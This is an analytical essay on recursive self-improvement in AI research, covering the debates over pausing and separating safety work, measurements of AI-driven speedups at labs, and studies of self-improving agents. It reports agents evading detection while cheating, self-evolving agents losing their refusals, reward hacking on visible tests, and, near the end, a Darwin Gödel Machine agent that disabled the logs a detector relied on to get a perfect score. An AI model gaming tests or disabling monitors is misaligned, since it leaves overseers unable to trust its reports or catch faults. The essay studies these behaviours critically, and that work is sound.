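Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, thinks the fear of recursive self-improvement has spread to practices that don't deserve it. In November 2026 he distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor on its own. Ball argues that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even humans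 don't do it, since parents don't design better brains for their children.

Ball considers Anthropic's recent research acceleration weak recursion, because he suspects people still specify most of the tasks. He compares some critics of recursive self-improvement to climate campaigners who moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. In his view, a ban on using AI to improve AI would sacrifice advances in medicine and materials. It would also make safety work harder, because every frontier company relies on AI to monitor its agents and help with alignment research.

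OpenAI would lose a great deal from such a ban, which is relevant to weighing Ball's argument even though he says he speaks only for himself. But he concedes that it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, and he supports laws against it worldwide, a position close to Bengio's ban. He also accepts that weak recursion alone could soon bring faster progress than anything so far, with greater risks in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine, so he supports placing outside evaluators inside the companies, public reports of worrying incidents, and audits.

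The comparison with iron is more convincing about speed than about faults. Bad iron can weaken the tools smiths make from it, but the iron does nothing to conceal the flaw. Bengio describes AI agents that tried to evade detection while cheating on their tasks. If such an agent writes training code, it could pass on a fault that its supervisors miss, even though they are still in charge.

Ball's objection is therefore a strong one against a ban on all research called RSI, and against any limit that leaves RSI undefined. It hardly applies to Bengio's proposal, which Ball's position largely supports.

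### The dispute over SURA

Critics of RSI research also disagree about whether a company should stop if its competitors won't. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies run by people who take the risk of misalignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who share the concern should quit, even if they work on safety, and countries that share it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

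Scott Alexander (2026) wants a coordinated slowdown. In *Introducing Plan A*, he supports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a joint system of AI regulation with China. But he thinks this probably won't happen, so he also wants to preserve a fallback that he calls Plan C.

Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarizes the fallback plan. Careful companies race to widen their lead over careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. Alexander objects that SURA would wreck this plan, since careful companies that stop early would have no lead left to use.

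The dispute matters for RSI research because AI would have to do much of the safety work during that lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that for Plan C to succeed, stopgap methods would have to keep AI systems safe until the systems can take over alignment research themselves. A rule that safety must come before automated research would forbid this approach. Alexander gives a very good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

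Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that Plan C amounts to racing. He wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and he considers Plan C the opposite. Any developer that believes it is the good one could use the same reasoning to speed up, and if several did, none would gain much of a lead. Mowshowitz accepts that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone concerned followed it fully. But he expects reasonable versions, in which some people quit and raise the alarm, to help with both a coordinated pause and the fallback.

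In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving describes a pause in which a lab stops its capability work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. He admits that companies may find this condition hard to apply because they would have ambiguous evidence about their competitors. The pause could cover only frontier training runs, or small-scale capability research as well. Under the narrower version, a lab could keep publishing papers on agents that edit their own code.

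Alexander's argument is also a better defence for lab employees than for academics. A careful company that stops gives up its lead over careless ones, but a university group that publishes a self-improvement method gives it to both kinds of company. Plan C therefore provides little reason to continue such academic work unless it helps safety more than capability. Krueger's objection to the research presented at workshops could therefore hold even if Alexander is right about the labs.

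### When AI writes the code and people choose the experiments

An AI system could write most of the code used to train its successor while people choose the experiments. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code, may already be close to this. A rule on self-improvement research would change how frontier labs work today if it covered this case, but might otherwise change very little.

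This is weak recursion by Ball's definition, and Bengio's ban would not apply because the process isn't fully autonomous. Brakel's demand probably would apply, but without a definition of RSI nobody can tell how much the company would have to cut back. Krueger's objection is hard to apply here because an engineer who uses AI to write code faster may have no interest in recursion. A ban broad enough to stop that engineer would also stop safety researchers from using the same tools. Reporting requirements handle the case best, because a company can report how much of its code AI wrote and how much of that code people reviewed without deciding whether to call the process RSI.

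Most of the argument for putting safety first still applies when people choose the experiments but no longer read most of the code. New models may arrive sooner, leaving less time to fix problems. People could miss a fault that the AI introduces, and a hurried company could easily cut back on code review to save time. The danger of an irreversible failure is lower, because people can still refuse to run the next experiment. A ban on strong recursion alone would attract wide support, including from Ball, but it would miss this case, where much of the danger is already present.

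The line between weak and strong recursion is also hard to locate. Suppose the AI proposes 20 experiments each morning, and people pick three. After a year of good suggestions, they approve all 20 without reading the details. People have chosen the experiments throughout, and no single day marks the change. Ball wants human control to be real as well as formal, but knowing who approves the experiments doesn't establish that. An inspector would learn more from how often reviewers reject proposals and whether they can explain the code they approve.

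## The argument that the research is too early to need a safety focus

Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia introduced the early-stage argument to this dispute in an email of a few sentences, after Foom asked the ICLR organizers about safety. He agreed that the organizers could make the emphasis clearer, but wrote that RSI was at an early stage and that they were "keen to encourage a broad range of methodologies aimed at skill improvement". Research on RSI safety, he wrote, would be "very welcome and strongly self-motivated".

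Zhuge did not explain why an early stage would call for less emphasis on safety. He may have meant that present systems are too weak to do serious harm, that safety research is of little use until the field settles on a few methods, or that researchers will take up safety without organizers asking them to. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a self-improving system could be too weak to cause a catastrophe but still be a good subject for safety research, and researchers might not take up that work unprompted.

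### Why present systems may be too weak to do much harm

Computing power limits what extra research labour can achieve. An AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may occupy thousands of chips for a week. In a simple economic model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If the number of chips stays the same, ten times as much labour makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. A shortage of fresh data could slow recursive self-improvement in a similar way.

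Judging research ideas is also harder to automate than writing code. An automated loop can test within minutes whether a program runs faster, and keep it if it does. There is no such test for whether an idea is worth six months of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit a view common among the researchers Field interviewed, that choosing experiments is harder for AI than running them.

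These are good reasons to doubt that anyone has a system that can run its own research programme. They give less reason to think present systems are harmless, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so without first redesigning themselves.

### From overpopulation on Mars to early aircraft

The idea that safety research should wait for the technology predates all of these loops. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The analogy implies that because nobody had landed on Mars, nobody knew what might make its cities crowded, and work on the problem would probably be wasted. Ng had taken part in the 2009 AAAI panel, whose report was similarly calm.

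Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered the comparison to overpopulation on Mars in *Human Compatible* (2019). He said AI research was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's version fits RSI research better, because overpopulation would be a distant side effect of settling Mars, while people who work on self-improving systems are deliberately trying to build what worries their critics.

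Ng's position later became less about timing. In 2023, when the heads of several labs signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, he said he could not see how AI posed any meaningful risk of extinction. Someone who holds that view has no reason to change it when the technology matures, so his argument differs from Zhuge's.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, made a more careful version of the early-stage argument in May 2024. A senior safety researcher had just left OpenAI, warning that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun compared this to someone in 1925 urgently wanting to control aircraft that carried hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. He argued that engineers could hardly have made jet airliners safe before the turbojet was invented.

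LeCun is right that nobody could have made jets safe in the 1920s, but people did work on the safety of the aircraft they had. For example, the Paris Convention of 1919 required a certificate of airworthiness for international flights. The equivalent for RSI would be to test today's self-improvement loops for reward hacking and the loss of safe behaviour. The AIDE² paper did some of this when it measured how often its agents cheated.

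LeCun still thinks that the technology needed for human-level AI has not been invented. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, safety methods for today's self-improvement loops might not carry over to the systems that eventually reach that level. But language models could still speed up research or cause serious accidents without reaching it.

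### Leaving problems until they appear

Zhuge's expectation that safety work would motivate itself also has precedents. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarizes AI Impacts' conversations with five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. All five expected AI to improve gradually. One of them, Rohin Shah, argued that AI systems would therefore fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically, and that researchers would learn from the minor failures.

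Adam Gleave told AI Impacts that safety work seemed "very premature" to a lot of people, who expected hundreds of times more researchers to work on the problem when it was closer. He thought early work could still be valuable if it laid foundations for those later researchers. He also thought the field had become "almost obsessed" with flashy results, and he did not expect it to put much effort into reliable systems until it faced strong outside or commercial pressure.

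Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, complained in the same interviews that many people had moved away from the idea of a sudden explosion without finding another reason to start safety work early. The argument about inherited faults offers such a reason, since a fault can spread through several generations of AI even if they improve gradually.

Bergal thought much depended on whether developers would fix the cause of a failure or just patch over it and put the system back into use. The pessimists she had in mind expected developers to patch over it. She added that economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to settle this question.

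The published literature on RSI gives little sign that researchers will do safety work without being prompted. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, less than 5% of the papers were about theory, limits or safety. Some of the papers on judges and tests are also useful for safety, but a field that has grown so quickly has had plenty of opportunity to produce more safety work.

### Collingridge's dilemma

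Critics of the early-stage argument can reply that an early stage is a reason to focus on safety, because that is when a field is easiest to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

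Half of the dilemma supports Zhuge. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. A safety programme for RSI that began in 2026 could similarly spend years on a problem that better methods would have removed.

Since nobody can foresee the harm, Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct rather than waiting. He advised detecting mistakes quickly, limiting the damage they do, and avoiding dependence on a technology that would be hard to alter. In a self-improvement loop, this could mean recording every edit, keeping earlier versions working, and testing the agent on something other than the score it is trying to raise. Researchers could adopt these habits without agreeing on which method will work best, and building them into shared software now would be much easier than adding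 them after hundreds of projects depend on it.

This answers the claim that safety research has to wait for settled methods when the precautions are general, but it is a weak answer when they are specialized. A method for detecting bad edits to a prompt may be useless for detecting bad changes to a model's weights, and the organizers invited papers on both kinds of change.

### How long "early" lasts

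The organizers described the field differently in the workshop abstract on ICLR's website, where they wrote that RSI "is moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". They mentioned agents that rewrite their own code and robots whose software patches their controllers, and expected such loops to "move from labs into production". They also considered control, and wanted to discuss how to "govern these loops without hand-waving".

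Zhuge's reply and the abstract could both be true if he was thinking of an AI system that designs its successor and the abstract is about agents that edit their prompts. But then the early stage of research on successor design doesn't justify neglecting the safety of prompt-editing agents, which can already be tested for safety if the method is ready for use in a product.

An early stage can also end between one workshop and the next. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Anthropic estimated in its June essay that this length doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, it will grow eightfold between annual workshops, for example from one hour to a full working day.

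The organizers also have to plan months ahead. Zhuge answered Foom in January 2026, and an annual workshop would not meet again until about April 2027. If the trend held, task length would grow more than thirteenfold in those 15 months. Handling longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a system better at improving itself. But the judgement that the research is "early" applies to a particular month, and the organizers of a yearly event have to rely on it for much longer.

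### What the companies report about their own progress

Whether the research is still early depends on how much AI already contributes to AI research, and most of the figures come from the companies doing that research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so some of the rise could come from a change in how the models rate it.

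In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend and found near-complete automation plausible by the end of 2027. Todd's estimate assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of the work, which is doubtful if judging ideas is the hardest part.

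Anthropic's June figures have similar weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but admitted that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. It also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

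OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company reports "strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

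An AI system that, like an intern, needs help with half of the longer assignments is useful but cannot run the laboratory. This evidence suggests that automated AI research is well beyond the hypothetical stage but still far from working without people.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on training, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no money from Anthropic but used the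 company's models for free during the work.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

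Anthropic is working at twice its old pace, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, although METR considers this number very uncertain. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and so far does little of the research on its own.

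METR also looked for the obstacles that sceptics expect, and found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study, and it says it isn't confident in the result. The finding weakens but doesn't refute the argument that limits on computing power and data will keep RSI at an early stage.

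Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had lost some confidence in this judgement because its models were beginning to reach the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the speedup had already passed a factor of 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

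Anthropic's September estimate of the speedup was still short of a doubling. Mowshowitz notes that the company put it at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5. A later estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7 times, and METR got its higher figure by including models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who judge the research by public models therefore see an earlier stage than the one Anthropic has reached.

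In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because models can cross such a threshold well before they become dangerous. The low risk supports the view that present systems are too weak to do serious harm, but a crossed threshold would mean the research was no longer too early to need watching.

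### The warning in Anthropic's S-1

In early November, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the definition requires overall progress to be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic has already met the definition.

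At least in Anthropic's case, the S-1 warning is hard to reconcile with the view that self-improvement is too immature to need attention. That is true even though a company has reason to list every conceivable risk in an S-1, since investors can sue over one it left out. The company may also hope that the warning will impress investors.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers, because progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

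Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. In the square-root model, with the same chips, algorithms improve three times as fast only if labour becomes nine times as productive. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that labour must become four to nine times as productive. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. If METR's doubling is real and AI caused it, the model that makes an explosion look difficult also implies that AI must already be making Anthropic's staff many times more productive.

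Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what the staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The match supports her estimate less than it appears to, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. In May, METR had also criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small. In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

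People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. *Not So Fast* describes a trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, but they took 19% longer with it. Today's tools are far better, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust the Slack polls.

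In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speedup very unlikely. By its demanding standard, AI would have to be worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Cotra's estimate is more than twice that speedup. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly after April, or some step in the reasoning that links the index to the researchers' productivity is wrong.

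### Doubts about the doubling

Outsiders can't easily find out which step that would be. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

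McCandlish's reason makes sense if AI is driving the speedup, and it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. METR's access still makes its conclusion more credible than a company's announcement, but it can't replace the evidence, especially because METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret that evidence.

The public evidence fits other explanations too. In November, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared how quickly Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had improved, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's similar acceleration came in late 2025 and may be the same change happening later.

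Some of the wider evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Bot Mutiny reports that the speedup fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers in its analysis. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

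A single large model could also distort the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have come from a bigger model with more compute, and may not last. METR's access to the compute data counts against this explanation, but Anthropic may still be tuning its models to its own tests.

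If a new training method caused a one-time change, progress should continue at its new rate, but if AI is improving the research that improves AI, the rate should keep rising. In the invented loop at the start, if gains go from three tasks a round to six and stay there, r is still 1. A single doubling, even a real one, is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. It matters more because it leaves less time to find and fix faults.

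### The kinds of self-improvement that are still early

Nobody has yet shown fully autonomous RSI, in which a system builds better successors without people, and METR's study is mainly about AI that assists human researchers. Loops that rewrite their own standard of success are also rare. LeCun's comparison is strongest for these kinds of RSI, because researchers who wrote a detailed safety standard today could easily write it for the wrong design. Researchers can still take general precautions and study how to detect a loss of control.

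The claim that the research is too early to need a safety focus is wrong for most of the self-improvement that academics publish. Developers are putting agents that edit their own prompts and code into products, and they routinely retrain models on model-written data. These systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so their safety work can be modest, with the least needed for a chatbot that revises its own draft. A team can check whether its self-improvement loop rewards cheating, whether safe behaviour survives each change, and whether someone can undo the change.

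Automated AI research is at an early stage in some places but not in others. Agents still fail at open-ended projects, and a university researcher who knows only the published systems could honestly say that the field has barely begun. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and probably speeds up the research, though the speedup may be less than double. Zhuge wrote his reply in January 2026, before most of these measurements existed. The organizers of a 2027 workshop would find the same reply much harder to defend.

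## The argument that safety can be handled separately from capability work

A researcher can accept that self-improvement research needs safety work and still leave that work to other people or to a later time. This separability argument is appealing because science depends on dividing labour. For example, someone who designs jet engines does not have to study how tired air traffic controllers get.

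People who build self-improving systems rarely defend this claim directly. Of its four main versions, two have some basis in what researchers and organizers have written, and the other two are inferred from how they work.

### Four versions of the argument

The simplest version of this argument is that safety specialists can study safety while everyone else develops methods. Nobody in the dispute over the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) says this outright, but the organizers' plans fit it. Their call for papers, *AI with Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists "alignment, security, and safety" as one of six headings for contributions, alongside others such as what a system changes about itself and when it does so. Contributors can therefore choose whether to address safety. Zhuge's remark that RSI safety research would be "strongly self-motivated" also implies that the people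 who care about safety will do the work.

There is a good case for leaving safety testing to specialists. They know which safety tests exist and how those tests go wrong, while a small group that has spent a year on a search method would probably write bad tests. Specialists are also more independent, since people who have built a system have reasons to find it safe.

Another version of the argument is that safety can wait until a method works. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In the main experiments, the agent's only goal was to score well on programming tests, and the researchers mostly leave adding safety to its goals for future work. They are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but accept that larger versions could be. They took precautions and don't claim that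 waiting is harmless, so they don't make the full separability argument.

Waiting to assess safety can save a lot of effort. AIDE², the system that rewrote an AI research agent, rejected 92 of its 99 rewrites. A full safety assessment of all 99 would mostly have covered code that nobody was going to use.

The workshop's call also contains wording that supports a third version of the argument, in which safety is ordinary reliability engineering. It explains its safety heading with the words "long horizon stability, regression risk", where a regression is the loss of something that used to work. It also invites work on rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. The organizers don't write that safety is limited to these problems, but they give no other examples. If safety is limited to them, any competent engineering team can handle it with existing tools, without first agreeing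 about superintelligence.

The last version treats self-improvement methods as neutral tools. On this view, a loop raises whatever score people give it, so responsibility lies with whoever chooses the score and uses the result. None of the researchers discussed so far has put it that way; the argument is inferred from how researchers present their methods. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues call coding agents potentially "dual-use", because they could help people maintain software or create harmful code, and judge that the benefits of the research outweigh the risks. But a researcher who weighs benefits against risks has accepted some responsibility for both. The best argument for neutrality is that the same loop could make an agent safer if safety were the score, which Zhang and colleagues also tried.

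### What a score protects

All four versions face the same technical objection. A loop keeps an edit when the agent's score rises, so it doesn't protect a safeguard that the score doesn't measure. Suppose an agent's instructions tell it to refuse to write malware, but its score counts only the ordinary programming tasks it solves. An edit that shortens the instructions might delete the line about malware and leave room for the agent to solve one more task. The loop would keep the edit without detecting that the agent had lost a safeguard, and this would happen without anyone attacking the agent.

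Even if such accidents are rare, one becomes likely after enough edits. Suppose each kept edit has an independent 2% chance of damaging an untested safeguard, and nobody repairs the damage. The chance of damage after n edits is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 13% after seven edits, the number AIDE² kept, and about 64% after 50.

The 2% figure is invented, and real edits are not independent. The risk is higher if the safeguard lowers the agent's score. An agent that sometimes refuses harmless tasks because they resemble malware will score better with less caution, so the loop will favour edits that make it less cautious. Other safeguards raise the score. An agent that checks its work before deleting a file will probably solve more tasks, so the loop will tend to preserve that habit without anyone planning it. Separating safety from capability work is therefore least risky for safeguards that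 also make the agent more useful.

In the same example, adding safety later can waste much of the work. Suppose nobody tests the safeguard until after the 50th edit, and it turns out to be broken. On average, the first damaging edit would have been around the 21st. If the later edits build on the damaged version, returning to the last sound one means discarding about 30 edits. With a test after every kept edit, only the edit that failed would have to be discarded. If that test caught 90% of damaging edits, the chance of a broken safeguard after 50 edits would fall from 64% to just under 10%.

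A team could also repair the safeguard and keep all 50 edits. That is easy when the repair only means restoring a deleted line of instructions, but it may be very hard when the damage is spread across a model's weights.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-improvement damages safeguards in practice. It compared how safely agents behaved before and after they changed themselves in several ways, including by retraining and by writing notes to themselves.

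A coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a standard set of software repair tasks for three rounds and kept notes on strategies it could reuse. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. The researchers then asked the agent for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

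A team that scored this agent only on software repair would have seen no sign of the change. The team could roll back to the original agent by deleting the notes, but it would first have to know that something was wrong.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that other teams had retrained on problems and solutions the models had generated themselves. These included four small models from a project called Absolute-Zero and a 70-billion-parameter model called AgentGen. All of them did worse on safety tests after the retraining. The researchers then repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two of the small models for 200 steps, testing safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, which is better for engineers than a sudden drop because regular tests could have caught the decline early.

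An agent that operates a computer and chooses its own training tasks changed more obviously. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

Another experiment is weaker evidence about self-improvement. The researchers gave seven leading models a memory of past cases, including which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of new cases, top models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had succeeded before, even though it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The experiment shows that models can learn the wrong lesson from misleading experience. But the researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand, so the results don't show how often agents would collect such experience on their own.

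The before-and-after comparisons also can't show whether the same amount of training on human-written data would have done less damage. If it would have done as much, the problem comes from training in general, and self-improvement mainly makes it easier to repeat the training many times without anyone checking.

### Scores that rise without real improvement

Adding a safety test to the loop's score is only as effective as the test itself, and self-improvement loops are good at finding weaknesses in tests.

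*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes their earlier ICLR workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. In that study, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics chips. They could see how fast each piece ran on its own. The researchers also measured whether a whole training program ran faster with the new code, but the agents couldn't see that result. The researchers tested three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and each run lasted 100 steps.

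In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The figure was 46.8% on ten other problems, such as scheduling and packing, where the agents saw only some of the test cases. The researchers count all of these cases as reward hacking, which is a loose use of the term, because code can run faster on its own without improving a larger program, even when there is no cheating. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of deception, but they show how often a rising score was misleading.

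The problem also got worse with time. In the graphics-chip tasks, the gap between success on the visible measure and on the hidden one grew from 26 percentage points after ten steps to 58 after 100. Zhao and colleagues think the agents found most of the real improvements early. If, for example, ten real improvements remain for every five edits that only raise the score, one in three kept edits will be false. Once only two real improvements remain for every five such edits, five in seven will be false. A plan to add safety once the method works would therefore start when the score is least reliable.

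The researchers also asked the agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. Without any review, the reward hacking rate on the graphics-chip tasks was 78.5%. It fell to 61.5% when agents had a 15% chance of reviewing their work after each step, but stayed around 80% when the chance was 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value should help, so part of the effect may be luck. Reviewing every new best score reduced the rate to 59.1% on these tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the others. A team that uses self-review therefore needs to keep checking its effect.

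SpecBench consists of 30 larger programming projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests check each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine them. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, so progress in capability did help, but additional rounds of search didn't reliably close the gap.

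In one of the researchers' examples, people guided an AI agent as it built a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agent tested its work on a large suite of valid programs, and the finished compiler handled these well. But it also accepted faulty programs it should have rejected, because the suite included none. The same problem arises in testing safeguards, since giving an agent only legitimate tasks, however many, can't show whether it is still able to refuse harmful requests.

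### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known system of this kind, and it shows how well such loops can work and how they can defeat a safety test. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with test results. These results cover only what the tests measure, whereas a proof would have covered all of the machine's intended goals.

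The system starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent uses a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score fell.

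After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, compared with 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon slowed, and it ended with a lower score than the full system. So the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents, which the AIDE² researchers could not establish for theirs. A version without the archive also did worse.

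In a section on safety, Zhang and colleagues report that they ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, and kept a complete record of the changes so that people could inspect or undo them. They monitored the agents and their code and found no harmful behaviour, though this is weaker evidence than the before-and-after tests in the study by Shao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge the main objection to their setup, which is that if the tests leave out safety, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations".

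In a separate run, the researchers gave the loop a safety-related problem. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have run a tool and made up the output, including reports that tests had passed. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this. One agent scored 1.67 with changes that actually reduced the problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had disabled the records that the detector relied on, against its instructions, and Claude's false reports continued.

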